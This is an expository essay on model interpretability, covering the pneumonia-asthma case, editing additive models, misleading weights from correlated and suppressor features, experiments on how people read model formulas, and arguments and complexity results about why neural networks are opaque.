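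One of the less accurate methods learned if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives examples, such as a rule that predicts high risk if the systolic blood pressure is below 60. On one of the datasets, the program also learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

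Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) recounts that when the researchers asked doctors about the rule, they replied that it was probably a true pattern in the data. They explained that asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals usually admitted those with pneumonia, often directly to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The 2015 paper presents this explanation as fact, but in Caruana's later account the doctors say "probably". The 46 features describe patients at admission and do not include the intensity of their later treatment, so the model could not be used to confirm the explanation.

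The rule correctly predicted who would die under the usual treatment, but the hospitals needed to know who would die if sent home. Cooper and colleagues had stated their assumption that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home. They needed this assumption because their data contained only inpatients, and a trial that sent patients home at random would have been unethical. If the doctors were right, the assumption fails for asthmatics. Caruana adds that the same prediction would be useful to an insurer estimating its future costs. The error was therefore a mismatch between what the model was trained to predict and how it was to be used, and no check of the patient records would have revealed it.

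### Editing the model

The researchers chose logistic regression instead of the neural networks for use on patients. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing the asthma weight from negative to zero or a positive number.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on data from the 14,199 patients and compared them with logistic regression and with random forests and LogitBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees.

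| Model | AUC on the pneumonia test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The best model had 46 terms for single features and 10 for pairs of features. One pair was age and cancer. Among cancer patients, the risk was highest for the youngest, while among patients without cancer it rose with age. Asthma had its own term, which again made a negative contribution.

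The researchers describe two ways to repair this. One is to set the asthma term to zero, which doesn't shift the predictions as a whole up or down because every term averages zero over the training patients. The other is to redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk. The 2015 paper only proposes these edits. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, later built GAM Changer, a program for editing additive models, and a physician on their team used it to remove the asthma effect from a pneumonia model.

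Setting the term to zero treats an asthmatic like any other patient with the same findings, although doctors believe she is in more danger. A positive value would reflect that belief, but the data contain no untreated asthmatics from which to estimate its size. Either way, the editor replaces a learned number with a medical judgement. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests instead adding a missing feature that is highly correlated with asthma and retraining the model. A record of how intensively hospitals treated each patient might work. Asthma would then probably raise the predicted risk, but someone would have to collect the additional data first.

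In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Caruana warned against deleting asthma from the data before training, because a model can learn the same pattern from other features that are correlated with asthma. Wheezing, for instance, is one of the 46 features and could account for part of the effect. If asthma stays in the data during training, much of the pattern ends up in one term, where an editor can find it.

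### Why the flaw would have stayed hidden in the neural network

The network of Cooper and colleagues had 63 inputs, because it received 17 of the 46 features in two versions. The inputs fed eight intermediate neurons, whose outputs went to a single output neuron, and the network had about 600 weights in total. Asthma entered through eight weights, one for each intermediate neuron, so no single weight determined its effect. Each neuron added asthma to the other 62 inputs before applying its non-linear function, so the effect of asthma on the result could differ from patient to patient. Someone who changed one of the eight weights could not have predicted how the result would change for every patient. Cooper and colleagues wrote that it is difficult to inspect a trained network or to add medical expertise to it.

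Testing the network on new patients would not have exposed the flaw either. The 4,352 test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and the asthmatics among them had presumably received the same intensive care. A model that rated asthmatics as low risk scored better on the test than one that rated them as high risk.

Nobody seems to have confirmed that the network had learned the pattern. Caruana writes that the team was "pretty sure" it had, because a less accurate model had found the pattern in the same data. The evidence for a similar flaw is firmer. According to *GAM Changer* (2021), an additive model trained on the pneumonia data gives patients over 100 a lower risk than patients 20 years younger, contrary to what doctors know. The same pattern exists in a random forest and in XGBoost, which both combine many trees, but it is harder to detect there.

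Caruana and colleagues explain that they rejected the network because they did not know what might be wrong with it besides the asthma flaw. It might have learned, for example, that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment. The researchers could have tested for the asthma flaw itself from outside, by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a few hundred patient records and comparing the predicted risks, and they knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining the network without asthmatics.

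This worry proved reasonable. The additive model of 2015 also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect the reason is again earlier and more aggressive care. The rule learner of the 1990s had produced no rules about these patients. A readable model can therefore expose a flaw in the data that has probably affected an opaque model too, but an opaque model may still handle a feature unsafely when the readable model has learned nothing about it.

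Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) later searched networks for such flaws more systematically in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*. They trained an additive model to imitate a network's outputs and inspected the additive model's curves. For a network trained on credit data, they compared the curves with the direction that experts expected for 16 features. Fifteen matched, but the curve for the number of months since the applicant last opened an account rose where it should have fallen. Because the curve came from the imitation, they checked whether the network had the same fault by varying this feature in the network itself. For 70% of the applicants, the network's prediction moved in the wrong direction.

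### Few parts, meaningful parts and recomputable parameters

The loan formula has three parameters, which the auditor could survey at a glance. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, so retracing a patient's risk means looking up 56 values and adding them, which takes perhaps half an hour. Caruana and colleagues also trained an additive model to predict which patients would have to return to hospital within 30 days. It has more than 4,000 terms, and they show only the six largest for each of three patients. One of these patients has a predicted probability of 0.93, compared with an average of about 0.09, a difference of roughly 4.9 in log-odds. Her six largest terms, mostly counts of recent hospital stays, add up to about 1.5, less than a third of that difference. The rest comes from thousands of small contributions, which a person could look up one at a time but would struggle to survey.

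The rule learner exposed the asthma pattern and the network did not, because a doctor can read one rule about asthma and object to it without knowing the others. Size does not explain the difference. The network had about 600 weights, and the rule sets that Cooper and colleagues tested had between 90 and 427 rules, with 192 to 1,040 conditions in total, so some of them were larger than the network. The doctor would find it harder to work out the result for a particular asthmatic. If the rules that apply to a patient disagree, the program adds up the strengths of the rules on each side, and other rules may outweigh the one about asthma.

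Even a plainly labelled part of a model may not mean what its label suggests. The heart rate curve in the pneumonia model puzzled Caruana and colleagues because it was flat from 40 to 120. They discovered that the data contained no patients in that range. For 91% of patients the recorded heart rate was 0, a code meaning that the rate was either normal or not recorded. The curve's odd shape led the researchers to this coding convention, which they could then look up.

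An auditor can recompute the parameters of a small tree or a naive Bayes model with a tally sheet, and for logistic regression she can at least check the balance sums. Only a computer can repeat the thousands of small corrections that produce an additive model's curves, but a person can still look up the cases behind a suspicious stretch of a curve. Hsiao and colleagues did this when their earthquake model lowered the predicted risk of ground movement where groundwater was very shallow, although shallow groundwater normally raises that risk. Only 21 training sites had groundwater less than 0.7 metres deep, and the ground had moved at just two of them, compared with about 42% of all sites in the dataset. The researchers suspect that a feature missing from the data, such as soil type, protected the other 19. They redrew this and other implausible stretches to fit the physics, which reduced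 the model's accuracy by 4–5%.

Recomputing the asthma weight would have produced the same negative number, because the training had worked correctly. The auditor would have learned that the pattern came from the patient records, but she would still have needed the doctors to explain how it got into them.

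## When a simple model misleads the person who inspects it

If a model is small enough, an auditor can retrace any of its results and still misjudge why it went wrong. A feature's weight depends on which other features are in the model, a path through a decision tree can include conditions that made no difference to the result, and a model can predict well without reflecting real-world causes. In experiments, people who could see a model's formula sometimes corrected its large errors less than people who could not.

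### Two features that record the same fact

Suppose a bank has two features for late payment, one from its own files and one from a credit agency. Each is 1 for a borrower who has paid late and 0 otherwise, and the two agree for every past borrower. A logistic regression could give them the weights 3 and 0, 0 and 3, 1.5 and 1.5, or 5 and −2. Late payment adds 3 to the log-odds of default in all four models, so they make identical predictions for these borrowers. An auditor who looked only at the weight on the agency's feature could conclude that late payment reported by the agency raises the risk, lowers it or has no effect, depending on which model the training produced.

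For ordinary linear regression, a formula in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* shows where the trouble comes from. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of two features with the outcome, and r₁₂ their correlation with each other. If everything is measured in standard deviations, the weights are

w₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²) and w₂ = (r₂ − r₁₂r₁) / (1 − r₁₂²).

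For identical features, both fractions become 0/0, so the data do not determine the weights. For nearly identical features, the denominator is tiny, which magnifies small differences. With r₁₂ = 0.95, r₁ = 0.50 and r₂ = 0.46, the weights are 0.65 and −0.15. The second feature gets a negative weight although borrowers who have it default more often. In a modest sample, r₁ and r₂ could easily change places by chance, and the weights would then change places too.

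Programmers often add a penalty on large weights, which can determine which of the three solutions the model learns. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights favours 1.5 and 1.5, where the sum is 4.5, over 3 and 0, where it is 9. A penalty on the sum of the absolute values leaves all three solutions tied at 3. The weight an auditor reads therefore depends as much on the penalty as on the data about borrowers.

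How the weight is divided starts to matter when the features disagree. If the agency's feed breaks and delivers 0 for everyone, a late payer's log-odds still rise by 3 in the first model, but by only 1.5 in the model with equal weights and not at all in the one that relies on the agency. The weights therefore help predict which model will fail, even though they are a poor guide to what late payment means.

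### A feature that only removes noise

A model may also need a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure rises with age, a model has to correct for age to make use of the reading. Four invented patients are enough to check this:

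| Patient | Blood pressure | Reading minus 20 if older | Ill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 120 | 120 | no |
| Younger | 130 | 130 | yes |
| Older | 140 | 120 | no |
| Older | 150 | 130 | yes |

Half of each age group is ill, so age alone does not predict illness. Any single cut-off on the raw reading misclassifies at least one patient, but after the correction, a cut-off of 125 classifies all four correctly. Statisticians call a feature like age a suppressor because it suppresses irrelevant variation in another feature. In the simplest case, which Haufe published with other co-authors in 2014, one feature is signal plus noise, the other is the same noise, and the best rule subtracts the second from the first.

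The suppressor's weight can be large. For the four patients, blood pressure has a correlation of 0.45 with illness and 0.89 with age, while age has a correlation of 0 with illness. The regression formula gives a weight of 2.24 to blood pressure and −2.00 to age. A doctor who saw these weights might object that the model treats old age as protection against the disease, much as the pneumonia models treated asthma. But the pneumonia records contained fewer deaths among asthmatics, whereas these records show no difference in illness between old and young.

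It is hard to say whether such a model "uses" age. Without age, it misclassifies one patient in four, yet its average output is the same for both age groups. Haufe and colleagues point out that in an audit for discrimination, a large weight on sex or race may mean either that the model exploits the attribute to predict the outcome or that it removes the attribute's influence from another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) contrasts suppressors with confounders, which do correlate with the outcome but may stop doing so in new data. An auditor might want to delete a confounder and keep a suppressor, but can't tell them apart by the weight alone.

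### Superfluous conditions on a path

Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has missed more than one payment or whose income is below 2. A decision tree for this rule might test missed payments first. An applicant with no missed payments and an income of 1 then follows the path "at most one missed payment, and income below 2" to a refusal. If the bank copies this path into its letter, it lists her good payment record among the reasons for turning her down, even though her low income alone was enough for the refusal.

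*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020), the source of the "x₁ or x₂" example, defines an explanation as a set of feature values that guarantees the result and from which nothing can be dropped. A path through a tree always guarantees its result, but it often includes unnecessary conditions. In the worst case, the number of unnecessary conditions grows with the number of features. For example, a tree for the rule "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and x₄, or …" with 20 features can have a path with 20 conditions to a result that two of them guarantee. Pruning doesn't help, since removing any question from such a tree would make it less accurate.

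Izza and colleagues also trained trees on public datasets with two established tools. For many of the datasets, most paths in the tree contained unnecessary conditions. In some trees, these paths covered up to 98% of possible inputs.

A path through a decision tree can also leave out a reason that would have been enough on its own for the result. An applicant with three missed payments and an income of 1 is refused at the first question, about missed payments, so her path doesn't show that her income is also too low. If she clears her payment record and applies again, the bank refuses her because of her income.

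### Weights and causes

Even when the data determine a weight precisely, it describes only how the model's output changes with the input. The first loan formula awards a point for every year at the current address. An applicant who stays there two more years will score higher, but nobody should expect this to make her better at repaying. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example, in which a genetic condition affects behaviour and a model detects the condition from that behaviour. Treating the behaviour would change the prediction but not the genes.

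Adding a feature to a model can also change the coefficients of the other features, even though nothing in the world has changed. Birth weight has a weak negative correlation with adult blood pressure. Suppose this correlation is −0.05, and current weight has a correlation of 0.3 with both birth weight and blood pressure. The coefficient for birth weight is −0.05 without current weight in the model and −0.15 with it. The second number compares people who weigh the same today, among whom those born lighter have gained more since birth. Which number is nearer to the effect of being born heavier depends on how birth weight, growth and blood pressure influence each other, which the correlations do not show.

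### Seeing the formula and missing the error

All these misreadings assume an attentive reader. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested how people actually behave when they see a model's workings. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The short version of the model was

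price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The long version had six more features. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave practically the same price, so that the groups differed only in how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part, about a fifth of them without a model. The others had to guess the model's price for each apartment before they saw it. The version of the paper published in 2021 gives their average errors:

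| | Two features | Eight features |
|---|---|---|
| Formula visible | $132,000 | $261,000 |
| Formula hidden | $206,000 | $239,000 |

The short formula helped people predict the model's output. Those who saw the long formula predicted it worst, although they had everything they needed to calculate it. When participants then estimated the actual price of ordinary apartments, seeing the formula made little difference. Their average error was between $232,000 and $248,000 with any version of the model, compared with $331,000 without one.

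The researchers also included a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula values it at $1,516,000, because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom however small the apartment is. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. The same happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

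In the third experiment, with 1,000 people, the difference disappeared. Participants had written down their own estimates for all the apartments before seeing the model. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd layout, and that people who had just worked out the model's price found it hard to move away from it. So in a fourth experiment, with 800 people, they dropped the guessing step and warned half of the participants about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula estimated $1.43 million on average, and those who didn't estimated $1.32 million. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

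This fits the idea that the formula had drawn attention away from the apartment. But the warning also asked people to consider the layout, so it may have worked partly as an instruction to lower their estimates. The experiments measured people's estimates, not what they noticed. They also tested only laypeople on one kind of model, and the apartment with three bathrooms was invented.

Later studies found that people misread other simple models too. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed a logistic regression or a decision tree that predicted diseases to 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants judged whether statements about the model were true, false or impossible to infer. When they saw the model's structure, only 50% correctly judged a statement that the display could settle. With a chart of each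 feature's importance, this rose to 68%, but people were also more likely to read things into the chart that it didn't show. One statement was that higher values of two features would raise the predicted risk. The chart didn't show whether higher values raised or lowered the risk, but most people failed to recognise such gaps. Those who over-read the explanations tended to be overconfident.

In logistic regression, how much a given input changes the probability depends on where the probability starts. In the bank's formula from the typing error example, a missed payment adds 0.8 to the log-odds, which raises a default probability of 50% to 69%, but one of 1.8% to only 3.9%. In a survey reported in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024), people could usually tell from the weights which way the output would move, but they were far worse at judging how much it would move than people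 who had weights for a linearised version of the model.

Professionals may also be misled. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI system with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. This is only indirect evidence about transparent models, because the clinicians saw explanations rather than a formula they could retrace.

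### How far an open model allows correction

A defender of transparent models can reply that people could identify each of these faults because the models were open. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the apartment with three bathrooms after seeing from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they note that such an analysis would have been harder with a black box. The researchers had time to look for weaknesses, while their participants had to estimate a price. A bank could have one specialist search the formula for weaknesses, and show its loan officers a warning when an applicant is unusual.

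The reply is strongest for superfluous conditions, where the tree contains all the information needed to identify them. Izza and colleagues give a fast procedure that lets one feature on the path take any value and checks whether a different result becomes reachable. For the applicant with an income of 1, changing the number of missed payments never leads to a loan, so the bank can drop that condition from its letter. The income condition stays because changing her income can lead to a loan.

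When features are duplicated, the auditor needs the data as well as the model. She can calculate how strongly the features correlate and then examine other models that fit about as well, which researchers call the Rashomon set. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) describes a tool for comparing and modifying the curves of many such models. But according to the paper, there can be so many usable combinations of features that it is unclear how a person could take them in.

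To detect a suppressor, the auditor can compare each feature with the model's output instead of reading its weight. Among the four patients, the average output is the same for young and old, so the comparison shows no link with age. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, applied this correction because the weights of its prediction models could not be interpreted directly. The correction needs only inputs and outputs, so it depends little on the model being transparent. For questions about the effect of an intervention, Haufe and colleagues insist that no one can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its data came about.

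An open model is also easy to edit, which is an advantage only if the editor understands it. Wang and colleagues designed their editing program for people who already know additive models, and tested it with seven data scientists on a loan-default model. Someone less careful might see the negative weight for age in the blood pressure model, recall the asthma rule and set the weight to zero. With the cut-off still at 125, the model would then classify the healthy older patient as ill.

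## What makes a model opaque

A formula can mislead even a reader who can retrace every step, and retracing the steps of a large neural network is not practical. But some networks are as short as a scorecard, so large networks must be opaque for a more specific reason than being networks. Researchers have attributed their opacity to the number of parameters, the non-linear steps, the lack of stated meanings for the neurons between input and output, and the way the networks are trained.

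### A network with two neurons

Suppose a bank keeps two records of late payment for each applicant, its own and a credit agency's. Let x₁ be 1 if the bank's record shows a late payment and 0 if it does not, and let x₂ be the same for the agency's record. The bank wants to flag the files in which the two records disagree. Two neurons are enough:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2 × h₂

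| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, a function called "exclusive or". Cinar and Gaussier (2017) present a textbook version of this network in their lecture slides. Both neurons have a plain meaning here. h₁ counts the late payments on record, and h₂ is 1 only if both records show a late payment. In that case, subtracting h₂ twice from h₁ gives 0.

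No weighted sum with a cut-off can separate files in which exactly one of two records shows a late payment from all other files. Suppose a formula flagged a file whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b ≥ 0, where each x is 1 if that record shows a late payment and 0 if it doesn't. It must not flag a file with no late payments, so b is negative. It must flag a file with one late payment, so w₁ + b ≥ 0 and w₂ + b ≥ 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b, which is positive. The formula would therefore also flag every file in which both records show a late payment.

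An auditor can check the two-neuron network completely because it has only four possible inputs. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles that number. With 64 features, the number in Bench-Capon's benefit networks, there would be about 18 quintillion possible inputs.

A larger network can also apply many different formulas, depending on which neurons are active. A neuron of this kind is either active or at zero. When only h₁ is active, the bank's network computes x₁ + x₂. When h₂ is active too, it computes x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 2 − x₁ − x₂. A late payment therefore raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second. Twelve such neurons have up to 4,096 combinations of active and inactive, each with its own weighted sum, so the sum the auditor writes out for one applicant may not apply to the next.

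Someone who knows what function a network computes still has to find out how it does so, because networks that compute the same function can have neurons that mean different things. The output max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) gives the same four results, but neither of its neurons counts late payments. One responds when only the bank has recorded a late payment, and the other when only the agency has.

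### Adding one property at a time

*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) examines five common properties of these networks. They have very many parameters, compute with continuous values, contain non-linear steps, rely on internal variables without a given meaning, and learn from small batches of examples in a particular order. Søgaard asks whether each property is enough on its own for inference-opacity, which concerns the model's results, or for training-opacity, which concerns the origin of its parameters.

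To test whether a property makes a model opaque, Søgaard adds it to a small decision tree or a small naive Bayes model and considers whether an expert could still explain the model. Removing the property from a network would be a poor test because other properties could keep the network opaque, just as a book that is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences stays hard after the sentences are shortened.

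Size passes this test as a source of inference-opacity. Most people would lose their way in a tree with thousands of nested conditions. Søgaard argues that a large naive Bayes model can be opaque too, even though each parameter stands alone and can be examined separately. His example is film reviews. In a review of 50 words, four positive words may outweigh two negative ones, and in a review of 100 words, eight may outweigh four. In a very long review, the reason for the classification consists of more words than anyone can keep in mind, and there may be no shorter list that explains it. The hospital readmission model, with its thousands of small contributions, is a real example. Size does not make the training opaque, however. Each parameter of a naive Bayes model still comes from simple counts, no matter how many parameters there are.

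Continuous values and non-linear steps do not by themselves make a model opaque, because transparent models have them too. Small naive Bayes models compute with continuous probabilities, and small decision trees are non-linear. Søgaard also adds a non-linear step to a naive Bayes model that estimates the probability that a product review is positive. The added rule labels the review "opinionated" if this probability is very high or very low. This rule is easy to understand, and so is the function inside most neurons, which he compares to a simple tax system with a threshold.

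Søgaard treats internal variables without a given meaning in the same way. Physicists multiply volume by density and call the result mass, and a decision tree that split on mass would be no harder to read than one that split on volume and density. A variable built from very many inputs would be hard to understand, but he attributes that difficulty to size.

Training in a particular order does make the training opaque, even for a model with two parameters. A perceptron, which is a weighted sum with a cut-off that learns from one example at a time, can illustrate this. Suppose it predicts default if

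w₁ × missed payment + w₂ × short time in job

is above zero. Both weights start at 0, and whenever the perceptron misses a default, the program adds the borrower's features to the weights. Borrower A had missed a payment and had a short time in the job, borrower B had only missed a payment, and both defaulted. If A comes first, the weights become 1 and 1, which also classify B correctly. If B comes first, they become 1 and 0, which also classify A correctly. Training ends without errors either way. But an applicant whose only risk feature is a short time in the job gets a prediction of default from the first version and of repayment from the second.

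An auditor can try both orders of two borrowers, but 20 borrowers can be ordered in 2.4 quintillion ways. Naive Bayes avoids the problem because its counts do not depend on the order of the records. Søgaard also mentions ID5R, a program that revises a decision tree with each new example but produces the same tree whatever order the examples come in. He therefore limits his conclusion to training without a guarantee that order makes no difference.

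A network's inference-opacity does not depend on how it got its weights. By an extraordinary coincidence, an untrained network's random starting weights could be identical to the weights of a trained network, and the two would then be equally hard to understand.

Søgaard concludes that large size is enough to make a model inference-opaque, and that order-dependent training is enough to make it training-opaque. He also conjectures that no small model is inference-opaque, but concedes that he cannot prove size is the only source. If he is right, many methods of simplifying a model do little to make it transparent. Some remove 95% of a network's parameters with only a small loss of performance, but a network that had a million parameters would still have 50,000.

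Parameter count is a crude measure of size, though. The bank's network extends to any number of records. If s is the number of inputs that are on, the neurons compute max(0, s), max(0, s − 1), max(0, s − 2) and so on. With output weights 1, −2, 2, −2 and so on, the network gives 1 whenever s is odd. For 1,000 records it has 1,002,001 parameters, yet anyone who notices the pattern can explain all its results in one sentence. A large model is opaque only if no short description captures what its parameters do, but training rarely produces weights as regular as these.

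### Internal variables without a stated meaning

Other philosophers attribute opacity to what the parts of a network stand for. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *Making AI meaningful again*, argue that deep networks do not use the properties by which people give meaning to what they perceive. In January 2019, for example, Google Translate produced "We have ordered flour to run" from a German sentence about ordering a man named Mehl to run, because "Mehl" is also the German word for flour. Landgrebe and Smith also cite networks that correctly classified an image as a flagpole, but classified it as a labrador after someone added a disturbance to it.

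These examples concern errors, but a model can make such errors without being opaque. A naive Bayes spam filter also treats words as meaningless signs. It might well block a letter from a Mr Prince because many fraudulent messages mention princes, but anyone could look up the count responsible. Landgrebe and Smith themselves suggest that the translation error arose because the training data contained too few sentences with surnames used in this way.

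Boge compares networks with the equation for a damped oscillation, in which one symbol stands for the damping and another for the frequency. If a scientist applies the equation to a population instead of a spring, every symbol gets a new meaning. In a network, only the input and output get new meanings, while the weights and biases remain numbers that training adjusted. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) similarly grants that networks are fully transparent as mathematics, but describes their logic as "largely semantically unintelligible". According to *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), the evidence does not justify a general belief that units and weights represent individual aspects of the thing modelled.

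Boge's argument is weakest in his example of an exclusive-or network. Nobody has to assign meanings to h₁ and h₂ in advance, because a reader can work them out in a minute. He remarks that in a network with hundreds or thousands of nodes, scientists will presumably be unable to work out what each weight represents, or will not bother. Here he is appealing to the network's size, as Søgaard would expect.

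In a case from particle physics, opacity is harder to explain by the model's size alone. Researchers trained networks to recognise traces of new particles in simulated collisions. The networks did nearly as well with basic measurements alone as when they also received quantities that physicists calculate from them, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before reaching the detector. The researchers inferred that the networks had learned to extract the information in these quantities from the basic measurements. They could recognise this because physicists already knew the quantities. If a network relied on a combination of measurements for which physics has no concept, a physicist might be able to write down the formula for that combination without knowing what it measures.

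This would be a real gap in her knowledge of nature, but not of the model. The molecular biologist's complaint about decision trees also concerns nature.

### Linearity and combinations of properties

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, gives linearity a larger role. He calls a model fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, intelligible if she can at least inspect it bit by bit, and tractable if it consists of well-defined computations, as every computer program does. He considers a simple linear model fathomable. A linear model with very many terms is not fathomable but is still intelligible, because the only obstacle is the reader's limited memory and attention. In a deep network, it is practically impossible to disentangle how the many inputs affect each other's influence on the output.

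Søgaard objects that a rule such as "report a confident result if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2" is non-linear, so it would count as unintelligible under Zerilli's criterion. Zerilli's own classification raises a similar doubt, because it lists random forests and boosted decision trees as intelligible, although neither is linear.

But Zerilli is right that a long formula and a network differ in more than size. Because a weighted sum is linear, the asthma term contributes the same amount whatever the patient's other features are, so a doctor can read it separately from the other terms. A doctor can also judge if-then rules one at a time, as with the pneumonia models, even when the rule set is larger than the network.

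Describing a model can also take more numbers when its features interact. A weighted sum of 20 yes-or-no features has 21 parameters, including the constant. If the effect of each feature may depend on all the others, a complete description can require a separate entry for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of feature values.

One objection to this is that the five properties make a model opaque in combination. Zerilli writes that non-linearity, large numbers of features and parameters learned with little human guidance "combine" to make networks opaque. Søgaard answers that some networks lack one or more of the properties, for instance because their parameters take only two values. Other methods are also large, order-dependent and reliant on unnamed variables, and people usually regard some of them as transparent. He also has not found a small opaque model in the literature.

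Søgaard's answer is convincing for small models, but it doesn't settle what happens in large ones, because his test always adds a single property to a small model. Non-linearity could leave a small model transparent and still determine how quickly a model becomes opaque as it grows. He also points out that one can generally translate networks into decision trees, whose computations seem no simpler. But the tree can be much larger than the network. The network that detects an odd number of late payments needs 20 neurons for 20 records, while a decision tree for the same task has more than a million leaves because it has to check all 20 records on every path.

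### The cost of answering a question

One can compare types of model by measuring how the computation needed to answer a question about a model grows with the model's size. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) does this for three questions about models with yes-or-no features.

For example, a bank might use a small scorecard that gives 4 points for a missed payment, 3 for a low income, 2 for a short time in the job and 1 for a recent move, and refuse anyone with 5 points or more. An applicant with the first three features scores 9, so the bank refuses her.

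- **What is the smallest change that flips the result?** Without the missed payment she would still have 5 points. She has to change two features, for example the missed payment and the low income, which would leave her with 2 points.
- **What is the smallest set of features that fixes the result?** The missed payment and the low income add up to 7 points, so they guarantee a refusal whatever the other features are. No single feature does.
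- **How many completions have the same result?** Suppose the bank knows only about the missed payment. The other three features have eight combinations, and seven of them lead to a refusal.

With four features, one can answer all this by listing 16 cases. With 60 features, a computer checking a billion cases per second would need more than 36 years, so it matters whether a shortcut exists. Barceló and colleagues looked for shortcuts in three types of model. Decision diagrams are like decision trees, except that branches may rejoin. In the kind they studied, no path tests the same feature twice. Perceptrons are weighted sums with a cut-off, like the scorecard. Multilayer perceptrons are neural networks with the same kind of neuron as h₁ and h₂.

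| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the result | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of features that fixes it | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set of features fix it? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Number of completions with a given result | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

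An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. Computer scientists treat problems with such algorithms as manageable.

NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. "Can changing at most five features flip the result?" is such a question, because running the model again will check any proposed set of changes. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a polynomial-time method for one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

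For problems in coNP, a "no" answer can be checked quickly. If someone claims that three features guarantee a refusal, one applicant who has those features and received a loan refutes the claim. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that combine the difficulties of NP and coNP. For example, finding the smallest set of features that fixes a network's result requires searching through the possible sets and ruling out every counterexample to each set tested. #P contains problems of counting all the solutions, which computer scientists believe are harder still.

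The table's shortcut for a scorecard is simply to rank the features by their points and change the most important ones first. For a decision diagram, it is to work backwards from the leaves, noting at each question the fewest changes that would lead to the opposite result. Networks are unlikely to have a comparable shortcut, because a network can imitate any logical circuit. The neuron h₂ already computes "x₁ and x₂", and max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x". One can therefore build a network that outputs 1 for exactly the solutions of a logical puzzle, so that counting the inputs that produce a 1 means counting the solutions.

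No type of model is easiest on every question. Finding the smallest fixing set is easy for perceptrons but NP-complete for decision diagrams, and even for plain decision trees. The fast procedure of Izza and colleagues removes superfluous conditions from a path until no more can be removed, but a different set may still be smaller. Counting is easy for decision diagrams but hard for perceptrons, where it amounts to counting the combinations of weights that stay under a limit. Linearity therefore doesn't make questions easy in general, since counting is easier for a non-linear tree than for a weighted sum.

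The perceptron is difficult only when its weights are unwieldy. If the weights are small whole numbers, one can go through the features one by one and tally how many combinations produce each total. A scorecard whose points add up to 200 needs a tally of only 201 entries. For other perceptrons, a computer can quickly approximate the count. Under the usual assumptions, neither shortcut works for networks.

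Multilayer perceptrons are never the easiest type in the table to answer questions about, which fits the common view that they are opaque. The table also bears on the dispute about size. All the questions can be answered for every type when the models are small, as Søgaard's conjecture would suggest, but the work needed to answer them grows much faster with size for some types than for others.

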